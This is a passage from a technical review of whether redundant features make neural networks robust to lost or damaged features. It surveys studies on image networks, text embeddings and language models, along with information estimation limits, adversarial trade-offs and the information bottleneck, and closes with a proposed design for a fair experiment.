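Grzywaczewski and colleagues interpret the low-variance directions as noise that the models do not need. But a direction is a combination of features, and its variance can be low for two reasons. If features B_1 and B_2 are copies, their difference is always zero, so the direction B_1 − B_2 has no variance even though both features are informative. A feature that never changes also produces a direction with no variance, but it cannot serve as a backup. The low-variance test therefore shows that the embeddings have unused capacity, but it does not show that they repeat evidence.

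Removing random directions is closer to a real failure. It lowered accuracy by 2 to 5 percentage points, which shows substantial tolerance, although the measure is lenient because the right answer only has to be among the top five guesses.

### What retrained probes show

In *Diffused Redundancy in Pre-trained Representations*, Nanda, Speicher and colleagues (2023) tested how well random subsets of neurons from the last hidden layer of ImageNet-trained networks worked for other tasks. They trained a *linear probe*, a simple classifier that computes weighted sums of its inputs, on each subset. On CIFAR10, a probe using 20% of the layer's neurons in ResNet50, a standard image network, came within 5% of the accuracy of a probe using the full layer.

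They summarize such results as

diffused redundancy = 1 − f/m

where m is the number of neurons in the layer and f is the smallest number of random neurons that reaches, on average, a chosen share of the full layer's accuracy. If 10% of the neurons are enough, diffused redundancy is 0.9. This is different from the degree of redundancy, which counts how many single features provide the same information. Diffused redundancy can be high even if every neuron is nearly useless alone.

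The table converts their results into numbers of neurons, with the required share set at 90%. The figures are approximate because they tried only a few group sizes, with five random draws of each.

| Network | Neurons in the layer | CIFAR10 | CIFAR100 | 102 kinds of flower | 37 breeds of pet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT S-16 | 384 | 115 | 192 | 192 | 77 |
| ResNet18 | 512 | 102 | 256 | 256 | 51 |
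| ResNet50 | 2,048 | 205 | 1,024 | 1,638 | 205 |
| VGG16 | 4,096 | 205 | 819 | 819 | 205 |

The number of neurons needed for CIFAR10 varies only by a factor of two across these networks, while layer width varies by a factor of more than ten, so much of the difference in their diffused redundancy comes from dividing by the width. When Nanda and colleagues tested a ResNet50 with only eight neurons in its last layer, nearly all of them were necessary.

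Redundancy was weaker for CIFAR100 and the flowers dataset, perhaps because they have more classes. But the number of classes can't be the only factor, because Nanda and colleagues found considerable redundancy for ImageNet, which has more classes than either. A network may encode the distinctions it learned in its original training more redundantly than new ones.

As the number of neurons fell, accuracy also dropped much more for some classes than for others, which the average accuracy doesn't show.

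All these results come from new probes trained on the remaining neurons. They show that a linear classifier can still extract the information, but they don't show whether a frozen decoder would work. The original networks' classifiers were not tested because they predict ImageNet classes rather than kinds of flower.

Nanda and colleagues also trained ResNet50 networks with dropout rates from 0.1 to 0.8, and another with a penalty on correlations between neurons. They expected these methods to spread information more evenly, but neither had a clear effect on diffused redundancy. This seems to conflict with Gutknecht and colleagues' finding that training with dropout made networks much less vulnerable. However, the layers in that study had only five neurons, and a layer of 2,048 may already have more backups than most tasks need. Gutknecht and colleagues also tested accuracy with the original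 decoder, which had been trained with dropout to work when neurons are missing, and a retrained probe doesn't measure that benefit. Nanda and colleagues tried only one strength of correlation penalty, so a stronger one might still have an effect.

### Text embeddings with half their numbers missing

More recent studies have tested text embeddings in a similar way, some with a frozen decoder. In retrieval, for example, software ranks documents by how similar their embeddings are to the query's, and the same rule works on shorter embeddings without retraining.

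In *Randomly Removing 50% of Dimensions in Text Embeddings has Minimal Impact*, Takeshita et al. (2025) tested six embedding models on 14 retrieval and 12 classification tasks. When they removed a random half of each embedding's dimensions, the models kept 87.3% to 99.6% of their retrieval scores and 95.4% to 98.2% of their classification scores. The results hardly depended on which half they removed.

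The classification percentages exaggerate the robustness, because a model can score well above zero by guessing. If a model is right 70% of the time on a yes-or-no task and loses all its information, it still gets 50%, or 71% of its original score. Guessing scores almost nothing in retrieval. This may partly explain why classification seems to tolerate more damage than retrieval in most of these studies.

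Takeshita and colleagues argue that overlap between an embedding's dimensions (its individual numbers) does not explain the tolerance. They saved copies of a model at successive stages of training and measured the average correlation between dimensions at each stage. The correlation fell during training, but the share of performance that remained after halving the embedding stayed about the same. This is weak evidence against redundancy, because the correlation fell only from about 0.095 to 0.090. Average correlation can also miss overlap among larger groups of features, as it does for two coin flips and their parity.

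Their own explanation is that many dimensions are harmful, so random removal takes out good and bad ones together. They removed one dimension at a time and found that the average score often rose. In the model Contriever, this happened for 498 of the 768 dimensions on retrieval tasks. But the changes were tiny. In another model, E5-large, removing any one dimension changed the average classification score by only a few ten-thousandths. One would also expect small changes in both directions if each dimension had many backups. None of the dimensions lowered the score on all 13 retrieval datasets, so few are likely to be harmful in general.

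When features are redundant, the effect of removing several together is also not the sum of the effects of removing each one alone, and Takeshita and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test combinations.

### Models that tolerate less

Some embeddings perform much worse when more of their numbers are removed. In *Redundancy, Isotropy, and Intrinsic Dimensionality of Prompt-based Text Embeddings*, Tsukagoshi and Sasano (2025) shortened embeddings to their first 128 numbers and tested how well the resulting clusters of texts matched known topics. E5-large lost about 13 points even though it kept 12.5% of its 1,024 numbers, while gte-Qwen2 lost only about 0.8 points with less than 4% of its 3,584. Keeping a random selection of the numbers instead of the first ones gave similar results.

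This is the same E5-large that kept about 96% of its retrieval score after losing half its numbers. A model can have enough overlap to survive one level of loss but not another, so a test at a single level doesn't show where its performance will collapse.

Tsukagoshi and Sasano link the difference to how the embeddings vary. They estimated *intrinsic dimension*, the number of independent directions in which the embeddings vary locally. It was about 11 for gte-Qwen2 with clustering instructions and about 40 for E5-large. Both are well below 128, so intrinsic dimension alone can't explain why E5-large did so much worse. But a curved surface can need more coordinates than its intrinsic dimension, as the two-dimensional surface of a globe needs three. The variation in E5-large's embeddings was also spread much more evenly over the available directions, so a short embedding captured less of it.

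The task instructions may matter as much as the architecture. gte-Qwen2 receives a description of the task along with each text, so it can use much of its embedding to encode the relevant distinction. On five classification tasks, it scored 76.3 with only two numbers from its embedding, compared with 75.7 for E5-large with all 1,024. Four of these tasks are yes-or-no questions, such as whether a film review is positive, so an answer requires at most one bit. Each test also involved training a new classifier on the shortened embeddings.

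How redundant an embedding is can depend on the task. When Kisako and colleagues shortened gte-Qwen2's embeddings, scores for classification, clustering and sentence similarity stayed nearly constant down to 256 dimensions. Scores for retrieval, which requires finer distinctions, were already worse at 1,024.

### When the baseline beats an objective

Takeshita, Takeshita and colleagues (2026) provide the best comparison between ordinary training and a special objective in *To MRL or not to MRL*. They trained two versions of each of five language models to produce text embeddings. The two versions differed only in whether training used the nested objective of Matryoshka representation learning, which rewards embeddings whose first numbers are useful without the rest.

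Takeshita and colleagues then removed numbers from the end, which is the loss that nested training is designed to handle. Ordinary embeddings still did better in almost every comparison until about 80% of the numbers were gone, and nested training helped only beyond that point. They suggest that the extra constraints in the nested training objective may slightly reduce overall quality.

They trained only small models on fairly few sentence pairs, so the crossover might be different in other settings. But their comparison of eight publicly available models does not suggest a large difference. Four of those models had nested training and four did not, and among the larger ones the two groups lost performance at about the same rate.

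### Language models

Removing features can harm text generation much more than it harms comparisons of embeddings. In their 2025 study, Takeshita and colleagues also removed half of the last hidden layer in two language models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B. They removed the matching weights from the final step, which uses this layer to predict the next word or word fragment (*token*), and did not retrain the models. The ranges show the results of removing the first or the last half.

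| Test | Llama intact | Llama halved | Qwen intact | Qwen halved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (multiple-choice questions) | 68.1 | 58.0–58.6 | 71.8 | 70.9 |
| SQuAD 2.0 (questions about a passage) | 51.87 | 50.07 | 50.12 | 50.07 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics problems) | 76.4 | 0.9–1.4 | 76.6 | 1.1–4.5 |

The apparent robustness of the SQuAD scores is probably misleading. All the halved models scored exactly 50.07, the score a model gets by declaring every question unanswerable, because 50.07% of the test questions have no answer. The models may therefore have lost all ability to answer the others.

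The contrast between MMLU and GSM8K is more informative because it shows that a layer can have enough redundancy for a single decision but far too little for a long series of them. MMLU requires one choice among four options, but a GSM8K problem requires a long sequence of tokens, and an early mistake can spoil the rest. If a solution has 100 tokens that must all be right, and the damaged model chooses each one correctly 95% of the time, the whole solution is right only 0.6% of the time.

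Redundancy may also vary between layers. In *A Brain-like Synergistic Core in LLMs Drives Behaviour and Learning*, Urbina-Rodriguez, Fountas and colleagues (2026) ranked attention heads in several families of language models by whether their interactions were mostly redundant or mostly synergistic. In DeepSeek V2 Lite, they instead ranked *experts*, blocks that the model activates selectively. Early and late layers were relatively redundant, and middle layers were relatively synergistic. Pythia-1B lacked this pattern at the start of training and developed it gradually.

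They then disabled components one after another. Starting with the most synergistic ones changed the predicted tokens more than disabling components in random order. In a separate test, they added random noise to the weights of a quarter of the components and tested the models on mathematics problems. Accuracy fell most when the noise affected the most synergistic components and least when it affected the most redundant ones.

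These results fit the idea that redundancy protects a network, but the ranking is based on how the strength of the heads' outputs varied over time, not on information about the right answer. Two heads that both become more active at the end of every sentence could count as redundant, even if they have different functions and neither could replace the other. The ranking also shows only which heads are more redundant than others, not how much redundancy the model has.

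The heads' position in the network may also explain some of the damage. The most synergistic heads are concentrated in the middle layers, whereas randomly selected heads come from all layers. If middle layers matter more for mathematics for reasons unrelated to synergy, disturbing heads there would do more harm anyway. Comparing synergistic and redundant heads within the same layer would help separate the two explanations.

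Other researchers have removed whole middle layers from language models with little loss of performance, which seems to contradict the finding that these layers are fragile. Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues suggest that those studies used tasks that require little integration of information. The difference between MMLU and GSM8K is consistent with this explanation, although it concerns the last hidden layer, not the middle ones.

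### Redundant images and networks that use one part

Some of the redundancy in networks comes from their inputs. In *Many Perception Tasks are Highly Redundant Functions of their Input Data*, Ramesh, Bisulco and colleagues (2024) trained separate networks on photographs that each kept only a limited range of detail. Keeping only fine detail made ImageNet photographs unrecognizable to people, but a network trained on them was still right 65% of the time. Accuracy was above 60% for every range they tried.

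They also divided images into *principal components*, directions ordered by how much the images vary along them. In CIFAR10, five of the 3,072 directions account for 90% of the variation. A network given only directions along which images vary least was right about 20% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing. Most of these results therefore show that photographs contain the same evidence about their labels in several forms, though the forms are not always equally strong.

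A single network does not necessarily use all these forms. Ramesh and colleagues trained networks on intact photographs, tested them on filtered ones, and found that the networks relied mainly on the directions with the most variation. The weaker directions also contained useful information, as the separately trained networks had shown, but the decoder had not learned to depend on it.

This is an example of a tendency called *simplicity bias*. When several features predict the target equally well, a network often learns to rely on the easiest one and neglect the others. One possible mechanism is *gradient starvation*. A network learns by reducing its prediction error, so once one feature makes the training predictions nearly perfect, almost no error is left to drive learning of the others.

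For example, let Y be −1 or +1, and let B_1 = 10Y and B_2 = Y. Both features determine Y completely, but B_1 is easier to learn from because it is larger. The decoder computes w_1B_1 + w_2B_2 and converts this sum s into a probability of 1/(1 + e^−s) that Y is +1. At each training step, the weight of a feature grows in proportion to

size of the feature × (1 − probability assigned to the correct answer)

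If both weights start at zero, w_1 is always ten times w_2. Since B_1 is also ten times as large as B_2, B_1 contributes a hundred times as much to the sum. When the sum reaches 5 in the correct direction, the decoder assigns 99.3% probability to the correct answer. The second factor has then fallen from 0.5 to 0.007, so learning has almost stopped, but B_2 contributes only 0.05 of the 5.

If B_1 fails and reads as zero, the decoder assigns only 51% probability to the correct answer. Its log loss rises by about 0.95 bit, entirely because of decoder mismatch, since B_2 still determines Y. Masking B_1 in some training examples would have increased the decoder's weight on B_2.

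In a deep network, starvation can affect the features too. Suppose B_2 is not available in the input, so hidden neurons have to compute it. If B_1 already removes nearly all the error, these neurons receive almost no signal to learn this, and their layer may never contain B_2. Even retraining the decoder could not then recover B_2 from that layer.

Simplicity bias is compatible with the copies that Doimo and colleagues found, because a wide network can repeat an easy feature in many neurons without learning a harder one. Suppose a burglar alarm uses a camera and a microphone, and the picture is easier to interpret than the sound. Ordinary training might produce 500 neurons that all depend on the picture and none that depend on the sound. Applying dropout to these neurons would hardly help, because the remaining copies would still predict the answer from the picture. Training would have to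 hide the picture to make the network learn from the sound.

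## Whether the objectives have been shown to deliver robustness

The direct test of whether a special objective protects a network better than ordinary training is to damage networks trained with and without it and compare how well they perform. Pinchaud proposed maximising the information in every subset of features but did not run this test.

### What Pinchaud measured

Pinchaud trained networks on MNIST digits and on a greyscale version of CIFAR10, then measured their error on new images. In networks with one hidden layer, the method lowered the error from 1.36% to 1.31% on MNIST, over 30 runs, and from 49.1% to 48.6% on CIFAR10, over 5 runs. In networks with two hidden layers, the penalties that spread information across features gave an error of 1.34% on MNIST, and adding the class term gave 1.28%. These last two figures are harder to compare because they come from unequal numbers of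 runs.

The gains are small. MNIST has 10,000 test images, so the one-layer networks made about five fewer mistakes and the two-layer networks about six. On CIFAR10, the networks made about 50 fewer mistakes but still misclassified nearly half of the 10,000 images.

Pinchaud never removed or corrupted a feature at test time, so the experiments measured clean accuracy, not the robustness that the paper argues for. Clean accuracy is poor evidence of robustness because COPY, UNIQUE and XOR all allow perfect accuracy while every feature is intact.

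Clean accuracy on MNIST could hardly have revealed the intended effect. By Fano's inequality, the features of a network with 1.31% error carry at least 3.18 of the label's 3.32 bits, so the objective could add at most 0.14 bit of label information to the full set. Most of its effect should appear in smaller subsets of features, which are not tested when every feature is present. A test that removed features could even have shown that the method reduces robustness, since its pairwise penalty discourages some of the overlap that lets one feature substitute for another.

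Searches by title and topic found copies of Pinchaud's paper but no later test of the same objective, though they could have missed a test reported in a paper on another subject.

*A General Framework for Interpretable Neural Learning* (Makkeh, Graetz and colleagues, 2023) tests related objectives that apply to one neuron at a time. Each neuron maximises a weighted sum of the redundant, unique and synergistic information that two groups of inputs provide about its output. One of the networks stored patterns in much the same way as the later networks of Blümel and colleagues, and its 100 neurons could recall 35 patterns when the starting patterns contained no noise. The researchers also tested recall from corrupted patterns, which measures robustness to noisy inputs but not to lost neurons.

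In digit classification, rewarding redundancy without coordinating the neurons can reduce accuracy. Schneider, Neuhaus and colleagues (2024) explain in *What should a neuron aim for?* that if every neuron is rewarded for encoding what the image and the label have in common, many neurons learn the same thing and the network performs poorly. They instead gave each neuron its neighbours' activity as input and rewarded information about the label that the neighbours did not already provide. This brought accuracy close to that of ordinary training. But it also discourages duplicate neurons that could serve as backups, so improving accuracy on clean inputs and improving robustness to missing or noisy ones may require opposite changes to an objective.

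### Limits on estimating information

Even a successful removal test would leave open whether mutual information was responsible, because training can only estimate it from examples. McAllester and Stratos (2018), in *Formal Limitations on the Measurement of Mutual Information*, proved a limit that applies to every estimator. Suppose a method takes N examples and returns a number that, with 99% confidence, does not exceed the true mutual information, whatever the data. With at least 50 examples, that number will then be at most

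2 ln N + 5 nats

at least 96% of the time. (A nat is about 1.44 bits.)

The proof resembles the birthday problem. A thousand draws from 34 million equally likely outcomes contain a repeat about 1.5% of the time. Without a repeat, they look like draws from a distribution with infinitely many outcomes. A lower bound on entropy that must be valid in both cases can't exceed 25 bits, the entropy of the distribution with 34 million outcomes. The same limit applies to lower bounds on mutual information, because mutual information can't exceed the entropy of either variable.

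With the 50,000 digit images that Pinchaud used for training, the limit is about 38 bits. That is enough to measure information about a ten-class label, which has at most 3.3 bits. The limit does matter for information about the image itself, which Pinchaud's surrogate is meant to increase, and for objectives such as Robult's that align two rich sets of features. InfoNCE, the usual estimator for alignment, has a much lower limit because it can't exceed the logarithm of the batch size, which is 7 bits for a batch of 128.

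McAllester and Stratos also found an error in the proof behind MINE, a popular neural estimator whose inventors had claimed it needed only a moderate number of examples. MINE's formula includes the average of an exponential, which very rare examples can dominate. A sample that contains none of these examples makes the estimate far too high.

For labels, overfitting is the more serious problem. The masking bound, H(Y) minus the masked loss, holds for the average loss on all possible images, but the loss on training images can be much lower. A decoder that has memorised its training digits has zero loss on them, which would suggest that the features carry all 3.3 bits even if the decoder guesses on new digits. Measuring the loss on new images avoids this. In 2026, Wen and colleagues still list scalable estimation in high dimensions and a standard way to evaluate information-based methods among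 the open challenges.

### When better estimates give worse features

Some methods that maximise mutual information work well for reasons that have little to do with mutual information. In *On Mutual Information Maximization for Representation Learning*, Tschannen, Djolonga and colleagues (2019) split each MNIST digit into top and bottom halves. They trained two encoders to maximise the estimated mutual information between the features of the two halves, then trained a linear classifier to recognise digits from the top half's features. A linear classifier trained directly on the pixels was about 85% accurate.

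In one experiment, the encoders were invertible, so the original pixels could always be recovered from the features. The true mutual information therefore stayed at its maximum throughout training. Accuracy still improved, and an increase in mutual information can't have been the cause. The researchers also trained an invertible encoder to make linear classification difficult. Its features did worse than raw pixels, although they had just as much mutual information.

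Two further experiments suggest that feature quality depends on the estimator and the architecture. In the first, a more flexible estimator gave a tighter bound on the information, but its features barely beat raw pixels. A simpler estimator with a looser bound gave clearly better features. In the second, the researchers trained two architectures to reach the same estimated information. A convolutional network, which detects local patterns, produced much better features than a fully connected one, although both reached about 94% accuracy when trained directly on the labels.

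These encoders learned without labels and nobody damaged their features, so the results are not direct evidence against Pinchaud's objective. That objective is also harder to satisfy with useless features. An invertible transformation that mixes features, such as replacing two bits with the first bit and their XOR, can change the information in single features while preserving the total. But applying a separate invertible transformation to each feature preserves the information in every subset and can still make the features much harder to use.

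### Information that the decoder cannot use

Suppose a feature takes the values 0 to 7 with equal probability, and the target is whether the value is odd. The feature carries 1 bit about the target. But a decoder that converts a weighted sum into a probability can only raise or lower its prediction steadily as the value grows, so it extracts about 0.03 bit. Three copies of this feature have a degree of redundancy of 3 and a vulnerability of 0, but this decoder still extracts only about 0.03 bit from them.

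Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, defined a quantity that accounts for this. Let V be the set of decoders that someone is able to use. The *usable information* is

I_V(B → Y) = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y|B)

where H_V(Y|B) is the lowest average log loss that any decoder in V can achieve with the features, and H_V(Y) is the lowest without them. If V contains every possible decoder, this is ordinary mutual information. In the example above, the usable information is 0.03 bit for the weighted sum and 1 bit for a decoder that can check whether a number is odd.

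Xu and colleagues illustrate usable information with encrypted messages. An encrypted message in principle contains as much information about an enemy's plans as the original text, because unlimited computation could decrypt it, but an ordinary reader can use almost none of that information. Decryption raises usable information, even though no computation can raise mutual information. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) applies the same distinction to neural networks, where a highly nonlinear encoding can contain a lot of information, little of it usable.

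Usable information is also easier to estimate. Xu and colleagues prove that the estimation error shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/√N if V is not too complex. An objective that maximised usable information in subsets of features would be closer to what masked training does, since masked training rewards only information that its decoder can use.

A frozen decoder is a stricter case than the definition covers. Xu and colleagues require V to include decoders that ignore the features, so usable information is never negative. A frozen decoder cannot switch to ignoring them, so if a lost feature makes it confidently wrong, its log loss can be higher than that of a predictor without access to the features.

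### Many weak features and an adversary

Redundancy can protect almost perfectly against random failures but not at all against failures chosen by an adversary. *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) shows why with a simple model. The target Y is −1 or +1 with equal probability. One strong feature equals Y 95% of the time and −Y otherwise. The other d features are weak, and each is drawn from a normal distribution with mean ηY and variance 1, independently given Y.

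With d = 10,000 weak features and η = 3/√d = 0.03, a single feature gives the right answer only 51.2% of the time. But averaging all of them reduces the noise a hundredfold, to a standard deviation of 0.01, so the average is centered three standard deviations on the correct side of zero.

| What happens to the weak features | Sign of their average is correct |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 99.9% |
| Half are lost at random | 98.3% |
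| 90% are lost at random | 82.9% |
| Each shifts by 0.06 in a random direction | 99.9% |
| Each shifts by 0.06 towards the wrong answer | 0.1% |

The attack shifts each feature by only 6% of its standard deviation, which changes the mean of every weak feature from ηY to −ηY. Averaging the features would mostly cancel random shifts of this size, but it does not reduce the attack's shifts because they are all in the same direction.

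The degrees of redundancy and vulnerability do not indicate this problem. The weak features have a redundancy of about 6.5 and a vulnerability of about 0.03, so they are very well protected by both measures. They also meet the condition of conditional independence given the target.

The strong feature withstands the attack, because a shift of 0.06 cannot turn +1 into −1. A classifier that uses only this feature is right 95% of the time with or without the attack. To do better on intact data, a classifier has to rely on the weak features. Tsipras and colleagues prove that a classifier with an error of at most δ on intact data has an accuracy of at most 19δ under attack. A classifier that is 99% accurate on intact data is therefore right at most 19% of the time under attack.

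In this model, the weakness of the features causes the harm, not redundancy itself. A hundred copies of the strong feature would be highly redundant and just as resistant as one. But an objective that rewards information in every subset does not distinguish a few strong features from many weak ones that provide equal information. Tsipras and colleagues found a similar pattern on MNIST when they trained linear classifiers using only the pixels that best predicted the label. Including more pixels raised clean accuracy but lowered robustness.

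*Rearchitecting Classification Frameworks For Increased Robustness* (2019) shows that the trade-off in this model improves when the attacker can't change some of the features. For example, if the attacker couldn't change half of the 10,000 weak features, a classifier that used only that half would be right 98.3% of the time under any attack on the others.

More recent experiments on image classifiers also distinguish robustness to ordinary corruptions from robustness to attack. *Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025) reports tests with 15 common corruptions, such as blur, noise and weather effects, on networks with bottlenecks of different widths. Accuracy on corrupted images fell from 77.2% with the widest bottleneck to 50.2% with one a fifth as wide, roughly in line with accuracy on clean images. Accuracy under attack was low at every width.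 The paper presents this as evidence that adversarial vulnerability is not just a lack of capacity. That evidence is limited, because accuracy already near the bottom has little room to fall. The results do show that a network can perform well on ordinary corruptions and still be vulnerable to attack.

### The information-bottleneck precedent

A related objective shows how easily a test can overstate robustness. The information bottleneck trains features Z of an input X to maximise

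I(Z;Y) − β × I(Z;X)

The second term rewards compression, and unlike Pinchaud's objective, this one does not reward backups. The hope is that features which are insensitive to irrelevant details will also be unaffected when an attacker changes those details. *Deep Variational Information Bottleneck* (Alemi, Fischer and colleagues, 2016) introduced a practical version and reported better resistance to adversarial attacks. Fischer and Alemi later reported that a refined version could outperform networks trained specifically on attacked images.

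Korshunova, Stutz, Alemi and colleagues (2021) re-examined these claims in *A Closer Look at the Adversarial Robustness of Information Bottleneck Models*. The attacks follow the *gradient*, the direction in which a small change to the image raises the network's loss fastest. If the loss barely changes near an image, the gradient is a poor guide, and an attack can fail even though a harmful change exists, a problem called *gradient obfuscation*.

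Tests on MNIST showed clear signs that some attacks were too weak to measure the bottleneck networks' robustness. One attack could change every pixel by up to half the full range, which is enough to turn any digit into a uniform grey square. No classifier can do better than guess on such images, which gives about 10% accuracy with ten digits. The networks scored higher, so the attack must have missed changes that would have worked. With a stronger attack and smaller changes, accuracy fell to zero as the number of random starting points increased.

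The results on CIFAR10 were less clear. Under a strong combination of attacks, ordinary networks had zero accuracy, while the best bottleneck network had 15.8%. But accuracy varied widely between networks that differed only in their random starting weights, and some of the remaining accuracy may be due to imperfect attacks. Korshunova and colleagues concluded that the bottleneck alone is not a strong defence and that their experiments did not settle whether it helps at all.

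One experiment used a two-feature problem with an obvious ideal solution. The sign of the first feature always gives the label, and its values range from -10 to 10. The second feature predicts the label correctly only 90% of the time, and its values range from -1 to 1. The label needs only one bit, so an ideal bottleneck would use the first feature and ignore the second. The trained network used both, and shifting the second feature by 1 was enough to make it misclassify inputs. An objective can therefore have a robust optimum that training does not reach.

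Wrong labels in the training data are another weakness. *Is the Information Bottleneck Robust Enough?* (2025) proves that features' information about irrelevant parts of the data is at most their total information about the data minus their information about the label. Compressing the features while preserving label information therefore limits how much irrelevant information they can contain. But if some labels are wrong, the errors count as part of the label, so the features preserve information about them too. Pinchaud's objective has the same weakness, and would also reward several features for repeating the same labelling error.

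### What a fair test would require

Each of the existing experiments covers only part of the question. Gutknecht and colleagues used a frozen decoder but removed one neuron at a time and did not test a subset objective. The MIRRAMS experiments hid inputs rather than learned features, and the Robult experiments removed whole modalities. A test of Pinchaud's objective would have to combine several conditions.

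The experiment should compare networks with the same architecture, the same number of features in the damaged layer, the same training data and equal tuning effort. One group would train normally, with weight decay, because wide networks can develop copies of features without any special objective. A second would train with masking, and a third with the subset objective. Masking is the most important baseline because it already approximates the subset objective and is simple to use. A fourth group could combine masking with the subset objective. The researchers should choose all settings on validation data before they see the test results.

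Researchers would then remove random features at several rates, for example 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% and 90%, because a network can tolerate one rate and fail at the next. Each rate needs many random draws and several independently trained networks. If accuracy has a standard deviation of one percentage point across networks, the difference in average accuracy between ten networks of each kind has a standard error of about 0.45 points, so a half-point difference could easily be due to chance. At least one test should replace the removed features with something other than zeros, because the masked networks were trained on zeros.

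Each damaged network should be scored twice, once with its frozen decoder and once with a decoder retrained on the surviving features. Comparing the two scores helps show where any advantage over masking comes from.

| The subset objective beats masking | Likely explanation |
|---|---|
| with both decoders | the surviving features carry more usable information |
| only with the frozen decoder | the original decoder makes better use of the same information |
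| only with the retrained decoder | the information survives, but the original decoder can't use it |
| only when no features are missing | better clean accuracy, not robustness |

Researchers could test robustness to noise separately by adding noise of the same variance to every feature, first independently and then with a shared component that moves the features in the direction that separates two classes. Averaging can't remove that shared component. Any claim of robustness to adversarial attacks would need tests using strong attacks with many restarts, and a check that accuracy falls to chance when the attacker can make very large changes.

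Finally, at least one task should depend on an interaction between inputs. For example, the network could receive images of two digits and decide whether exactly one is odd. No objective can protect this answer against a missing image, but a good one might protect it against failed hidden features by producing several copies of the answer or of each digit's parity. Because Pinchaud's method prepares one layer at a time, this task would also test whether its early layers preserve evidence that becomes useful only when a later layer combines it.
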